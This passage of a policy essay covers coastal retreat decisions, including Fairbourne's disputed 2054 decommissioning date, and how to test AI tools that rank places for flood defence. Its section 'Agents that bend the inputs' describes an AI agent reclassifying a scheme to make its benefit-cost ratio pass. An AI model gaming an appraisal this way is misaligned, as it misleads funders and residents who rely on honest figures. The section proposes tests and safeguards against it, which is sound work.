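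Many residents first learned of this at a public meeting in May 2011, when the plan was already in draft. One person interviewed for the research said the plan didn't set out who would pay or who would authorise the work.

The plan doesn't give a year for clearing the village or use the word "decommission", according to Cambrian News, but council members and officials used the word in public and gave the date as 2054. The Welsh Government (2022) published an official email from 2020 with the aim of having "no residents left after 2054" at high risk of tidal flooding.

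The effect on the village was immediate. Williams reports in *Fairbourne residents fight UK's first 'climate refugees' label* that homes halved in value and sales fell through overnight. Cambrian News puts the fall in value at 40 to 50% and found in January 2023 that only cash buyers could purchase. Angela Thomas, the community council's clerk, sold her late father's four-bedroom house for £170,000, 35% less than the £260,000 or so she thought it should have been worth. These figures come from residents and reporters rather than a sales index, but they are consistent with one another.

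Nobody offered residents compensation, and at one stage the council considered charging them £6,000 each towards demolishing their homes. Ending the defence of an inhabited village on those terms would be abandonment, and residents began to suffer the effects four decades before it was due to happen.

The engineering case is also in dispute. The official estimate for defending Fairbourne over the next century is about £115 million. Graham Hall, a geologist formerly at Aberystwyth University, proposed a scheme for under £10 million. He argues that the shingle bank in front of the village will grow as the sea rises, because storm waves throw pebbles on top of it. His wife, Margaret Hall, adds in *Fairbourne* (2022) that the council's £27 million estimate for decommissioning includes nothing for people's homes.

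That omission could change the result even if the official estimate for defence is right. Fairbourne has about 420 homes and businesses. If owners received more than about £210,000 each on average, decommissioning would cost more than the £115 million estimated for defence. The comparison is rough because the two sums cover different periods.

An independent review found the 2013 assessment reasonable, according to Cambrian News. Tony Jones, a hydrologist who endorsed Hall's approach, said he was no expert on Fairbourne and that the estuary posed a significant threat. A place with a 1% chance of flooding each year has a 37% chance of staying dry for a century, so the village's lack of flooding since the 1920s, which residents point to, doesn't show that the risk is low. The official view of the hazard therefore looks stronger, although the review doesn't seem to have settled what a sufficient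 defence would cost.

The authorities have nonetheless backed away from the date. A November 2022 newsletter said there were "no current plans to decommission the village". In February 2026 Natural Resources Wales' *Shingle restoration planned to help protect Fairbourne* announced that contractors would move shingle from the north of the beach to the eroded south, repeating work from 2020. Hall had recommended much the same. Cambrian News (2026) describes a new partnership of public bodies and the community council, and notes that nobody has ever clearly set out a strategy for decommissioning.

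Anyone who sold at half price in the meantime lost money because of a date that the authorities no longer defend.

### How a verdict can make itself true

Machine learning researchers call a prediction performative when publishing it changes the outcome it predicts. A ranking of villages can easily have this effect. Suppose a tool estimates that a village's defences would cost £10 million and bring £12 million in benefits, a ratio of 1.2, and that £9 million of those benefits depend on house prices. If a leaked draft lists the village for retreat and house prices halve, the benefits fall to £3 million + £4.5 million = £7.5 million. The ratio drops to 0.75, and the village no longer passes the cost-benefit test.

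Either recommendation would look correct afterwards, even though nothing about the sea, the land or the houses has changed. If the tool recommends protection, prices hold and the ratio stays at 1.2, but if it recommends retreat, prices fall and the ratio then supports retreat. Retraining the tool on the latest sales would reinforce whichever recommendation came first.

Some valuation rules block this loop:

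- **Risk-free prices.** The appraiser values each house as if it faced no flood or erosion risk, usually from sales of similar houses on safe ground nearby. Flood appraisals in England normally work this way.
- **Rebuilding costs.** FEMA's method values damage to a building mainly by what it would cost to repair or replace, which doesn't fall when buyers stay away.
- **Ignoring the scheme.** When an English public body buys land by compulsion, the valuer disregards any change in price that the scheme itself caused.

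Paying owners the pre-disaster price, as FEMA does in buyouts, protects them less than it seems to. If a government announced a retreat plan ten years before the storm, the announcement has already lowered the pre-storm price, and the government can mistake the lower buyout cost for a bargain.

The European model avoids the problem with prices because it estimates assets from local income, but its result still depends on the number of residents. On the example coast, where incomes are $40,000, a dike needs about 94 residents per kilometre. A village with 110 would pass, but it would fail if a fifth of them left after an unfavourable verdict, leaving 88. The tool should therefore also use the population from before the first announcement, unless people were already leaving for other reasons.

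This loop probably did not decide Fairbourne's fate, since the policy came before house prices fell. But the research for the Welsh Government found harm to businesses and tourism as well as to house values, and fewer shops and visitors would weaken any later case for defending the village. A verdict can also provoke opposition that undermines it. Fairbourne's residents fought the plan and gained the support of sympathetic scientists, and the authorities softened their position.

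### The case for telling people early

Officials should not keep such assessments secret. A family taking out a thirty-year mortgage on a threatened house needs the information more than anyone, and secrecy would leave them with the whole loss. Hidden assessments also tend to come out, and residents who discover one will have good reason to distrust the next plan.

Part of the fall in Fairbourne's house prices may have accurately reflected the homes' limited life. If a house will be gone in 2054 and its owner will receive nothing, a buyer in 2013 is paying for 41 years of use instead of an indefinite period. The missing years are worth 30% of the price at a 3% discount rate and 44% at 2%, and the second figure would explain most of the reported fall. In that case, the announcement mainly revealed a loss that the policy had already created, and the real faults were the unreliable date and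 the lack of compensation.

Some people make good use of the information. Gary Malloy moved to Fairbourne in January 2023 knowing about the 2054 date, when he would be 83, and told Cambrian News that the village was paradise. A cash buyer in his sixties or younger can accept a risk that a bank offering a thirty-year loan may refuse.

A guarantee could limit the harm. Suppose the government had promised in 2013 to buy any Fairbourne property it closed in 2054, at an average of £200,000 in today's money. At a 3% discount rate, the promise would have had a present value of about £60,000 per property, or £25 million for all 420. It would have moved the loss from the owners to taxpayers, and would have cost almost nothing if the village proved defensible. Banks would also have had less reason to stop lending.

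The best time to announce is therefore probably as soon as a government can publish an offer along with the risk, even if it hasn't yet decided on retreat. It can publish the trigger for retreat, the measurements so far, what owners and renters will receive if the trigger is reached, and who will pay. APA Hawaiʻi's *Charting Hawaiʻi’s Path* describes a proposed retreat programme for Hawaii that includes clear triggers and due process for owners. In June 2026, a paper for the Irish government's climate advisory council called for preparations for land loss to start immediately (The Irish Times' *Irish coastal communities face erosion in ‘urgent crisis’ and need relocation* (2026)).

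Officials should release the hazard data even if they have no money to offer yet, because waiting for it could become an excuse for saying nothing. They can inform buyers of the flood risk without condemning the village, provided they map the whole coast to the same standard. Fairbourne's residents complained that the council had singled them out when neighbouring places faced a similar risk from the sea.

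A promise of protection can mislead people as badly as a threat of retreat. Edgemere, a working-class, mostly minority neighbourhood of New York City, lies between the Atlantic and Jamaica Bay. During Hurricane Sandy in 2012, more than five feet of water entered Baba Ndanani's house there, and he had to swim across the street. The city later pledged to raise the shoreline on the bay side. *‘We are forgotten here’* (Simon, 2025) reports that work had not begun ten years after that pledge, although the city was already raising shorelines and installing floodgates around Lower Manhattan.

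The city also ran a voluntary buyout programme in Edgemere, with little success. Ndanani says he does not intend to leave because he loves the place, so he might have refused any offer. But he and many of his neighbours still hope for the raised shoreline. A household that turns down a buyout because it expects protection has not chosen to live without it. In the invented village, waiting is cheapest only if the interim works are built and the money for a dike or a move is available ten years later. If neither happens, the village will have spent ten years at risk.

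## Testing the AI tool before its ranking is used

Retreat triggers and buyout offers depend on estimates of damage and cost, and AI tools now help produce many of those estimates. No public body is known to let AI decide which places to defend. But if an official funds projects in the order a tool lists them, its ranking has largely determined the decision, even though a person signed it. The tool should therefore be tested before officials use its ranking.

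### What is in use in 2026

Most available tools help people find information or write documents. In June 2026, CDP, which collects climate disclosures, launched an explorer with Google. The explorer is meant to connect hazard data with what governments have disclosed about their plans, according to BusinessGreen's *CDP launches AI-powered 'Adaptation & Action Explorer'* (2026).

FEMA's *Planning Assistant for Resilient Communities (PARC) Pilot Project* describes a trial of generative AI for drafting American communities' hazard plans. FedScoop reported in late 2024 that the trial was still at a preliminary stage. An initiative called AIDE comes closer to setting priorities. According to StateScoop, it is looking for existing technology that could help state and local governments plan for disasters and allocate resources. *Perils and opportunities of AI for public climate services*, from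 November 2026, still calls it a challenge to build AI into routine decision-making of this kind.

Research has the same gap. The studies that Mehryar and colleagues reviewed mostly assessed risk. Only 29% appraised policies, and 6% helped to carry them out. Most of the risk work dealt with hazards and what lies in their path. Few studies dealt with vulnerability, which depends on factors such as inequality and social ties that are hard to quantify. The review is becoming dated, since its survey of experts is from mid-2022, before chatbots were in wide use.

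Researchers seem to have kept neglecting vulnerability. Of 241 studies of machine learning and farming communities in the Global South, most from 2024 to 2026, 63% predicted or monitored hazards and 34% supported decisions. Only 2.5% assessed vulnerability, and none checked whether an adaptation had made matters worse. A buyer therefore can't assume that researchers have tested a ranking tool on the places most likely to lose from it.

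### Comparing flood models house by house

The first test is to run the ranking on flood estimates from two independent companies. *Model Risk in Physical Risk Models* (Amornsiripanitch, Biswas and Wylie, 2026) compares estimates for about 83 million American houses from CoreLogic and First Street, two of the best-known suppliers. For every $100,000 it would cost to rebuild a house, expected annual flood damage averages $55 in CoreLogic's estimates and $58 in First Street's. But their estimates for the same house differ by $90 on average, more than either company's average estimate.

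The flood models mostly disagree about which houses are at risk. The correlation between their estimates, which would be 1 if they matched perfectly, is 0.20 for individual houses. Averaging over neighbourhoods of a few thousand people raises it to 0.34, and averaging over counties raises it to 0.53. A village of 80 people is much smaller than one of these neighbourhoods, so averaging over its houses probably won't help much.

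A twofold difference between models' damage estimates is enough to change a funding decision. The £10 million wall in the invented village had a benefit-cost ratio of 0.70 at a 3.5% discount rate, based on expected annual damage of £300,000. If another company's model estimated the damage at £600,000, the ratio would be 1.41.

Estimates of the combined risk from flood, wind and wildfire differ most in neighbourhoods that are poorer, older and more rural. This is partly because the risks are higher there, but it also means the estimates are least reliable in the kind of place most likely to fail the economic test.

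The same problem occurs within Los Angeles County. Pollack (2026) reports in *Unlocking the benefits of transparent and reusable science for climate risk management* that two models agreed on only 24% of the properties that either placed in the 100-year floodplain. For some cities in the county, the models' estimates of the people and property exposed differed by a factor of 4 to 18. Brett Sanders, who worked on the comparison, told Smart Cities Dive that a change of data product "could shift where the budget goes".

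Checks against past floods are more encouraging, at least for totals. In *Validation and Comparison of U.S. Loss Estimates from Catastrophe Flood Models*, Dusseau, Zobel and Schwalm (2026) found that three models used to price federal flood insurance predicted average yearly losses of $1.80 per $1,000 of cover. Actual claims since 1978 averaged $1.74, a difference of less than 4%. But claims since 2000 averaged $2.37, which makes the models' prediction 24% too low for that period.

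The other models varied more. First Street's national loss estimate was roughly twice the insurance models', and one company's estimate for Florida was about 13 times lower than the others. First Street's average matches CoreLogic's in the newer comparison, perhaps because Dusseau and colleagues used its 2021 figures and looked only at official floodplains. A model with a correct total may still assign the losses to the wrong houses, and villages where nobody is insured have no insurance claims to check it against.

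### The dispute over Zillow's risk scores

In November 2025 Zillow, the largest American property website, stopped showing First Street's risk scores on its listings. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Zillow Removes Climate Risk Scores From Home Listings* carries a *New York Times* report that the change affected more than a million listings. Estate agents had complained that the scores hurt sales, and some homeowners had found no way to challenge them. Zillow still links to the scores on First Street's site.

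According to Carrier Management (2025), a Californian listing service made the formal complaint after noticing that many houses with very high flood probabilities hadn't flooded in decades. For a single house, decades without a flood are weak evidence, as they were for Fairbourne.

Past flood records can be a good test of a model when they cover many houses. If the model gives each of 1,000 houses a 5% chance of flooding per year, about 360 should have stayed dry for the past twenty years. If 900 did, the model probably overestimates the risk. The houses need to be spread over many rivers and coasts, because floods hit neighbours together. Somebody also has to check that no new flood defence explains the result.

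First Street's founder replied that the scores measure exposure, not damage. If two feet of water surround a house whose ground floor is three feet above the ground, the house is exposed but suffers no damage. A tool that treats these scores as measures of damage will overstate the benefits of defending a village built on stilts.

Doss-Gollin Lab's *New PNAS Paper on the Need for Transparent Climate-Risk Research* (2026) points out that no instrument measures the probability of a 100-year flood, so there is often no independent way to tell which model is right. An agency can still find the villages whose result depends on which model is used and send surveyors to measure floor heights and drains there before it decides. Averaging the two models' results would hide those villages.

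### Places that are missing or filled in

A tool can also rank a place badly because it locates the place wrongly or can't locate it at all. The Climate Financial Risk Forum, a British industry group, asked 13 companies to rate the same 100 properties and to locate 20 addresses of varying completeness. GARP (2025), an association of risk managers, published the results. One company put a well-known Boston shop in Atlanta, about 1,500 kilometres from where the others put it. The companies also disagreed widely about the location of an address in the Philippines.

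The organisers accidentally left the minus sign off the longitude of a Scottish property, which placed it in the North Sea. This turned out to be a useful test. Some companies queried the location, some returned no result, and some used the address to correct it. Others reported hazards for the location in the sea.

A related weakness of language models is that they contain more information about famous places. *EcoScapes* tested a chatbot, based on IPCC reports, on two German towns. The chatbot identified the river that runs through Erlangen, a city of more than 100,000 people, but for Roßtal, with about 10,000, it proposed flood barriers that didn't suit the place. Adding a report drawn from satellite images improved the advice for Roßtal but made it worse for Erlangen, where the report sometimes missed the rivers. The images came only from days with almost no cloud, so they could also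 miss water that appears in the wet season. The test covered only two towns, and the graders knew which system had written which answer, so it illustrates the weakness but doesn't reliably measure it.

Three checks would catch most of these errors:

- **A roll call.** Take a list of inhabited places from a source the tool doesn't use, such as school registers or tribal governments' own records, and confirm that each place has its own entry.
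- **A count on the ground.** Visit a random sample of small settlements and compare the houses, floor heights and residents with the tool's figures.
- **An invented village.** Ask a language model for advice on a village that doesn't exist. If it supplies a population and a flood history, it will probably do the same for a real village it knows nothing about.

The tool should also mark every figure that it filled in with an average. In the European model's damage formula, a metre of water inside a house destroys half its value. If a tool lacks floor heights and assumes that every floor is half a metre above the ground, it calculates that the same flood destroys only a third. For a village built at ground level, that assumption cuts the estimated benefit of a wall by a third.

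### Rankings that change with the assumptions

The next test keeps the data fixed and varies the assumptions. The table uses the kilometre of coast from the European model's dike example, with three discount rates (1%, 3% and 5%), three costs of moving a person (3, 6 and 10 times local income) and three values of η (0, 1 and 1.4), the power that sets the distributional weights. That makes 27 runs for each village. Average national income is $40,000, taxpayers on average incomes pay for the dike, and residents would bear their own moving costs.

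| Residents per km | Income | Runs in which the dike is cheaper | What changes the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $40,000 | 0 of 27 | Nothing |
| 150 | $40,000 | 18 of 27 | Retreat cost |
| 200 | $40,000 | 24 of 27 | Retreat cost and discount rate together |
| 200 | $10,000 | 17 of 27 | Mostly η |
| 600 | $40,000 | 27 of 27 | Nothing |

People need to decide what to do about the three villages in the middle, and the last column shows what they need to settle. For the 150 residents on average incomes, an engineer's estimate of the cost of moving could settle the matter. For the 200 poorer residents, most of the disagreement is over how much weight to give a poor household's losses, which an engineer can't determine.

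The village of 200 people on average incomes shows why the test has to vary the assumptions together. With a 3% rate and a factor of 6, the dike is cheaper than retreat, and it stays cheaper if only the rate falls to 1% or only the factor falls to 3. If both fall, retreat costs $24 million and the dike $34 million. A tool that changed one number at a time would report that the dike is always cheaper for this village.

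If the tool favors the dike in 18 of 27 runs, that doesn't mean there is a two-thirds chance that the dike is the right choice, because somebody chose the 27 combinations and could have chosen others. An agency should therefore publish the ranges before it sees the results. Otherwise, a sponsor could narrow them until the recommendation for an inconvenient village stopped changing between runs.

### The same village described differently

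When a language model drafts the advice, a tester can give it two descriptions of the same village that differ only in the residents' income, ethnicity or legal status. If the model recommends relocation more often for one description, something other than the flood risk is affecting the advice.

Published tests of this kind deal with individuals rather than villages, and with models that are several generations old. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) asked Anthropic's Claude 2.0 for yes-or-no decisions in 70 kinds of case, varying only the person's age, gender and race. Without special instructions, the model tended to favour women and non-white people and to disfavour older people. Telling it not to discriminate considerably reduced the gaps.

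*What's in a Name?* (Haim, Salinas and Nyarko, 2024) found bias in the other direction. The study asked GPT-4 and other models for advice about named people, such as what to offer them in a negotiation, and the advice was worse for people with names common among Black people and women. Putting a relevant number in the question removed most of the difference, while adding descriptive detail sometimes increased it. This suggests that a model should be given the village's measured damage and costs instead of a colourful description, but the two studies disagree enough that a buyer has to test the model it will use on the task it will perform.

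One pair of answers is weak evidence, because the same model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose it recommends relocation in 62% of runs for one description and 50% for the other. With 20 runs of each, the margin of error on that 12-point gap is about 30 points. With 200 runs of each, it is about 10 points, so the gap is probably real.

Some changes to a test case should change the tool's advice. If the only change is that the residents are an Indigenous people with their own government, the advice should now mention their consent. The tester should write down beforehand which differences in advice the law requires and treat any others as faults.

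Good scores on general climate tests are no substitute for testing the tool itself. Liu, Xie and Jiang (2026), in *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change*, found that about 60% of the content of such tests consists of looking up facts, whereas real users more often want advice or help with writing. Advice can also be accurate and still leave out important trade-offs, such as what residents would lose if their village were not protected. Shi, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Unfolding the Interdisciplinary Complexities of Climate Science*, built a language model for climate questions and gave it 220 tasks written by experts. The model discussed trade-offs explicitly in 45% of them and took uncertainty into account in 47%. The general models it beat, such as GPT-4.1, are now old, and current ones may do better.

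### Agents that bend the inputs

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as collecting data, filling in a spreadsheet and writing the report. If a council tells an agent to produce an appraisal that passes, changing an input may be the easiest way for it to succeed.

The agent could easily improve a scheme's benefit-cost ratio by reclassifying it, because England's rules add 60% to early cost estimates for most schemes but only 30% for natural flood management. The £5 million wall with £7 million of benefits failed at its official cost of £8 million. If the agent classifies the wall as natural flood management because the plan includes some planted saltmarsh, the cost falls to £6.5 million and the ratio rises to 1.08.

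This may happen more often with some models than others, so a funder should ask which model a consultant uses. Even if an agent skewed only one appraisal in a hundred, a programme of 1,000 appraisals would include about ten skewed ones.

A buyer can directly measure how often the agent passes schemes that should fail by giving it schemes that can't honestly pass. The buyer should tell the agent to appraise the scheme in half the trials and to get it through in the other half. If more schemes pass under the second instruction, the agent is responding to pressure from the client.

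People skew appraisals too, but an agent can do it faster because it can try hundreds of combinations of inputs in an afternoon and submit the one that passes. The remedy is much the same for both. The funder should fix the discount rate and the cost allowances itself, keep a log of every change to an input, and recalculate the ratio with a separate program that the agent can't edit.

### Officials who follow the ranking

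Agencies usually respond to worries about AI by promising that a person will make the final decision. That helps only if the person sometimes disagrees with the tool for good reasons.

In the best experiment with real officials, the results were fairly reassuring. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, gave 1,345 Dutch civil servants a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. The civil servants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In an earlier round, 904 members of the public followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group. The civil servants did not show this bias, but they took part soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had used a discriminatory algorithm and wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit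 fraud. Officials without such a recent scandal in mind may be less careful.

A score can also change what people pay attention to, even when they are free to ignore it. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Distort Human Decision-Making in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021), 2,140 members of the public made simulated government decisions. When they saw an algorithm's estimate of the risk that an applicant would default on a home-improvement loan, they became more cautious and gave out 8.3% less aid. Similarly, an official who sees a benefit-cost ratio beside each village may give less thought to its school or graves.

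Outside the laboratory, American insurers seem to rely mostly on one risk model, even though they lose money when they misjudge a risk. Amornsiripanitch and colleagues examined 9.5 million home insurance policies and found that premiums were almost ten times as sensitive to CoreLogic's estimates of wind and wildfire damage as to First Street's. Premiums weren't higher where the two companies' estimates differed. A busy ministry probably won't do better without a rule requiring it to consult a second model.

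Before it starts using a ranking, an agency can test its reviewers by planting errors in a sample of appraisals, such as leaving out half of a village's houses, and counting how many they catch. It can also ask half the reviewers to record their own view of each village before they see the score. If those reviewers catch many more errors, the agency should have everyone work that way. Reviewers also need the time and authority to disagree, because most will accept the ranking if they have to write a page only when they depart from it.

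Residents will notice some errors that no reviewer can, such as a sea wall that isn't on the map. The homeowners who objected to their scores on Zillow had nowhere to send a correction. A public tool should show each community its own data early enough for corrections to change the ranking.

### What cheaper appraisal could do for small places

These tests cost money, but doing without AI isn't necessarily safer, because the existing system already leaves out places that can't afford to apply. In the survey by Mehryar and colleagues, the obstacle experts mentioned most was a lack of staff who understood both AI and climate science. A village council with seven members usually has no one who understands either, and may not have an engineer or an economist.

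A language model that drafts competent applications could help some of those places apply. In FEMA's national competition, good drafting could earn a small town many of the 20 points for the written account, though not the 30 for a finished engineering design. Richer towns will use the same tools, so the places likely to gain most are those that otherwise wouldn't have applied.

The more ambitious use is to let residents build the model rather than only comment on someone else's. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) designed a procedure for this. People describe a problem in ordinary language, and a language model identifies the actions, objectives and uncertainties. It then suggests other points of view, combines everything into one specification and writes a working program, with researchers checking each step. With ChatGPT 5.2 Instant, the procedure produced acceptable programs for two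 textbook problems, lake pollution and an electricity market, after a few rounds of correction.

A resident of a threatened village might explain that the boats have to stay within walking distance of the houses. The procedure could make that a condition on every relocation site, and the residents could see at once which sites it rules out. At present, a consultant might take weeks to do the same, or leave the condition out.

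Nobody in the study lived with the problem being modelled, so the study shows that the software can work, but not that residents would trust it or recognise their concerns in the result. When the language model suggests other points of view, it may bring up renters or fishing crews whom nobody invited to the meeting, but an official in a hurry could treat its guess at their opinions as a consultation. Before anyone uses the program, residents should hear its assumptions in plain language and have the chance to correct them.

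## Setting up the decision, with a worked example

The ministry needs to decide how even a tool that passes every test should treat places that score badly. It can let the tool recommend the best-scoring plan regardless, change the objective so that these places score better, or set constraints that every plan must meet and have the tool report how much they lower the best achievable score. These designs can help different villages, even with the same data and budget.

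### One budget, three designs

Suppose a ministry has $80 million to spend across five places, one of which is a business park where nobody lives. All figures are present values in $ million, and the ministry can't build part of a project.

| Place | Project | Cost | Benefit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | Full defence | 40 | 100 | 60 |
| Suburb B | Full defence | 20 | 36 | 16 |
| Business park E | Full defence | 20 | 30 | 10 |
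| Fishing village C, 250 people | Full defence | 20 | 12 | −8 |
| | Interim works | 10 | 6 | −4 |
| Indigenous village D, 300 people | Full defence | 30 | 9 | −21 |
| | Interim works | 10 | 5 | −5 |

If the tool maximises net benefit, it funds the town, the suburb and the business park, for a total of 86, but none of the villages.

The second design multiplies the villages' benefits by 2.64, the distributional weight for people on half the average income at η = 1.4. C's full defence is now worth 31.7, so the program funds it instead of the business park. The plan's unweighted net benefit is 68. D still gets nothing. Its weighted benefits of 23.8 don't cover the $30 million cost of a full defence. Its interim works would now pass the cost-benefit test, but there is no budget left for them.

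A higher weight eventually helps D, but at the expense of other people's homes.

| Weight on C and D | What the program funds | Net benefit without weights |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.5 | A, B, E | 86 |
| 2.5 to 5.2 | A, B, C | 68 |
| 5.2 to 16 | A, C, interim works in D | 47 |
| Above 16 | B, C, D | −13 |

Weights can't guarantee any protection to a particular place. At η = 1.2, the bottom of Acland's plausible range, the weight is 2.3 and the money for C's wall goes to the business park instead. D gets its interim works only if the weight exceeds Acland's limit of 5, and the suburb is then left undefended. To defend D fully, the program has to drop the town.

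Louisiana evaluates its coastal projects with a program called the Planning Tool, described in the Coastal Protection and Restoration Authority's *2023 Coastal Master Plan* (2023). Because critics had complained that earlier measures favoured affluent areas with expensive buildings, the agency gave equal weight to the dollar value of expected damage and the number of buildings damaged, according to American Press' *Louisiana coastal agency unveils new master plan*. The draft plan selected 12 levee projects, at an expected cost of $14 billion. Unlike the 2017 plan, it included no community-scale projects for raising houses, flood-proofing them or buying them out, as WWNO (2023) reported. The new weights could change which places got a levee, but they did not provide any protection for places where a levee made no sense.

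Under the third design, every inhabited place must have a funded option, which can be less than a full defence. Only one plan in the example meets that condition within the budget. It funds the town, the suburb and the interim works in both villages, for a net benefit of 67.

The price of a constraint is the net benefit given up to meet it. Here it is $86 million − $67 million = $19 million, or about $34,500 for each of the 550 villagers. Of this, $10 million is the net benefit lost by not defending the business park, and $9 million is the amount by which the interim works cost more than the damage they prevent. The plan does almost as well as the weighted plan and gives something to both villages.

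For the guarantee to pay for itself, the unpriced losses it avoids would have to be worth at least $34,500 per villager.

The tool also has to report the combined price of the villages' guarantees. Guaranteeing C alone would cost $14 million and D alone $15 million, but guaranteeing both would cost $19 million, because both displace the same business park. If ministers saw only the separate prices, they might drop D's guarantee expecting to save $15 million, when they would save only $5 million if they kept C's.

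A larger budget can lower the price. With $100 million, the ministry could also keep the business park, and the price would fall to $9 million. Showing the result at several budgets can also reveal when more money stops helping. *Restoring Power Fairly* (2026) studied the order in which to reconnect areas after a disaster. Without a limit on cost, its fairer plans cost 52 to 88% more than the cheapest one. Loosening a cap on cost from a factor of 1.25 to 1.5 did not improve one of the two kinds of fairness the paper measured.

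### What the guarantee leaves unsettled

The interim works will wear out. Suppose they last ten years and the ministry then builds both full defences, at the same costs and benefits as today. The costs of those defences would exceed their benefits by another $29 million, or about $22 million in present value at a 3% discount rate. The net cost of keeping both villages for the long term is therefore about $41 million, or $74,000 per villager. If the ministry announces only the $19 million, residents may think it has promised to protect them permanently when it has committed to only ten years.

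The villagers also have to accept the works, and they may not. D's people might prefer to put the $10 million towards a new site. If both villages refuse and the ministry can take its $20 million back, it can fund the business park after all and regain the whole $19 million. That gives the ministry a reason to make a bad offer, so the money should stay reserved for the villages while they negotiate.

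The plan also uses the whole budget. If the works in D cost $11 million instead of $10 million, no plan meets the constraint. The tool should then report that the budget is $1 million short, and it should never drop D to stay within budget.

### The Dutch rule

The Netherlands has had a law of this kind since 2017. By 2050 at the latest, everyone living behind the country's main flood defences must have a yearly risk of dying in a flood of no more than 1 in 100,000, according to the Delta Programme's *Delta Decision*. The country uses cost-benefit analysis to decide where to provide more protection than this.

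The minimum works through a short formula, which ENW, a Dutch network of flood experts, sets out:

yearly risk of death = chance of a flood × share of people present who die × (1 − share evacuated).

In a small, deep polder (low land enclosed by dikes), a flood might kill 10% of the people present. If nobody can get out in time, the dikes may fail no more than once in 10,000 years on average. In a large polder where 1% would die, the limit is once in 1,000 years, or once in 100 if 90% of residents can leave beforehand. The formula doesn't include the number of residents or the value of their houses, so the minimum standard is the same for 200 residents as for 200,000.

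A separate calculation finds the level of protection that minimizes the combined cost of dikes and remaining flood damage. It uses a discount rate of 5.5% and counts each death as a loss of €6.7 million. The stricter of this result and the minimum becomes the basis for the standard. Suppose cost-benefit analysis supports a limit of 1 in 2,000 for the small polder and 1 in 30,000 for a city where the minimum is 1 in 1,000. The polder then gets its minimum of 1 in 10,000, and the city gets 1 in 30,000. ENW reports that the minimum determines the standard for about a third of the country's 234 stretches of dike.

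The rule took decades to reach this form. After a flood in 1953 killed 1,836 people, a committee calculated the best level of protection for Central Holland and set standards for the other coastal areas by comparing their potential damage with Central Holland's. In 2008 a second committee recommended making protection everywhere at least ten times stricter, without analysing costs and benefits. *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands* (Kind, 2014) describes the optimiser that researchers then ran for the whole country. The results supported stronger dikes along the Rhine and Meuse but no general tenfold increase, and many coastal standards already looked relatively high. Other researchers studied the risk of death separately, and the final decision was left to politicians.

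The Delta Commissioner, who oversees the national programme, proposed the new standards in September 2014. The lower house of parliament passed the bill on 7 July 2016, according to the Delta Programme's *New flood risk management standards bill passed by House of Representatives* (2016).

Politicians chose the minimum knowing what a stricter one would cost. Bos and Zwaneveld (2017), in *Cost-benefit analysis for flood risk management and water governance in the Netherlands*, report that a limit of 1 in a million would have required another €5 billion of investment. The economist Jan Tinbergen applied the same idea in 1954, before the law existed. He calculated that the planned sea barriers would cost about €0.5 billion more than their measurable benefits, and presented the difference as the price of greater safety.

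Voters may accept such a system more readily than politicians fear. Van der Most (2010), in *Equity And Efficiency Considerations In Setting Standards For Flood Protection*, found more public support for unequal protection than decision-makers expected.

The guarantee doesn't cover people who live outside the dikes, and most of the main defences don't yet meet their standards. About 80% of the roughly 9 million people behind those defences had the minimum protection in 2020, and the Delta Programme expects only 82% to have it by 2029.

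The order of the work also matters, because 2050 is a long way off. Jorissen, Kraaij and Tromp (2016), in *Dutch flood protection policy and measures based on risk assessment*, explain that the programme first ranked projects by the chance of a flood times the damage it would do, which puts thinly populated polders low on the list. The programme for 2017 onwards ranked them by how far each dike fell short of its own standard. The later method is much better for a small place whose standard is based on the risk of death.

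The Dutch also share the cost of strengthening dikes. Central government pays half, the regional water authorities together pay 40%, and the authority that manages the dike pays the other 10%. A poor district therefore has to raise less money than it might under the English or American rules.

The country is rich, and dikes are the cheapest response on 75% of its coast according to the European model, so the guarantee probably costs less there than it would in most places. Its law shows that a government can combine a guaranteed minimum with an optimiser, but not whether Senegal could afford the same minimum.

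### Who sets the constraints and when residents come in

An elected body should set the constraints in a published rule before anyone sees which places the rule affects. The Dutch experts did the calculations, but parliament passed the standards, and a software supplier should have no more say than those experts did. An Indigenous people's power to refuse removal belongs to its own government, so the ministry has to enter it as a fixed constraint.

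Before legislators vote, the agency can run the tool at three or four guarantee levels and show them the total cost of each without naming the places. This should make it harder to bargain for a particular district, though in a small country legislators will probably guess which places are involved.

The rule also has to define "inhabited place". It should count only people whose main home is there, or a row of beachfront holiday houses could qualify for the guarantee. For an isolated farmhouse, the funded option might just be an offer to buy it.

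Residents need to contribute before the list of options is final. If nobody had proposed interim works in the example, full defences for all four inhabited places would have cost $110 million, and the tool would have shown the guarantee as unaffordable. Residents are often the ones who know that raising one road or moving the fuel tanks would give a community ten more years. They should contribute again to correct the data, and a third time to respond to the plan.

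### What the tool may output

The tool should always give ministers at least two plans, the best one without the constraints and the best one with them, along with the difference in net benefit. It should also show who remains at risk under each plan. *Efficient or Fair?* (2020), a study of the Rhine in Germany and the Netherlands, points out that decision methods based on cost-benefit analysis seldom show the geographical distribution of flood risk.

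| Situation | The tool may report | The tool may not report |
|---|---|---|
| A place scores badly | Costs and benefits of every option, and the price of guaranteeing one | "Retreat" as a decision |
| No plan meets every constraint | The shortfall, and which constraints conflict | A plan that drops one |
| The result changes with the assumptions | The range, and the assumption responsible | A single average score |
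| Data are missing | "Not assessed" | Zero benefit |
| Residents haven't answered an offer | "Awaiting answer", with the money reserved | A plan that spends the money elsewhere |

These restrictions apply to verdicts, not to hazard data, which the agency should still publish for every place.

A language model can explain these plans or translate residents' wishes into conditions, but it shouldn't choose the plan. Pei and colleagues think such models are better suited to helping planners than to planning alone, because they don't reason reliably enough over many steps. An exact search program can choose the plan, and another program can check the result.

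### Offers, appeals and reviews

A public body that refuses or withdraws protection should make residents a funded offer at the same time. The offer should let residents move together or separately, cover renters, value homes as if the plan had never been announced, and name who will pay. It should stay open long enough for people to visit a new site and argue about it.

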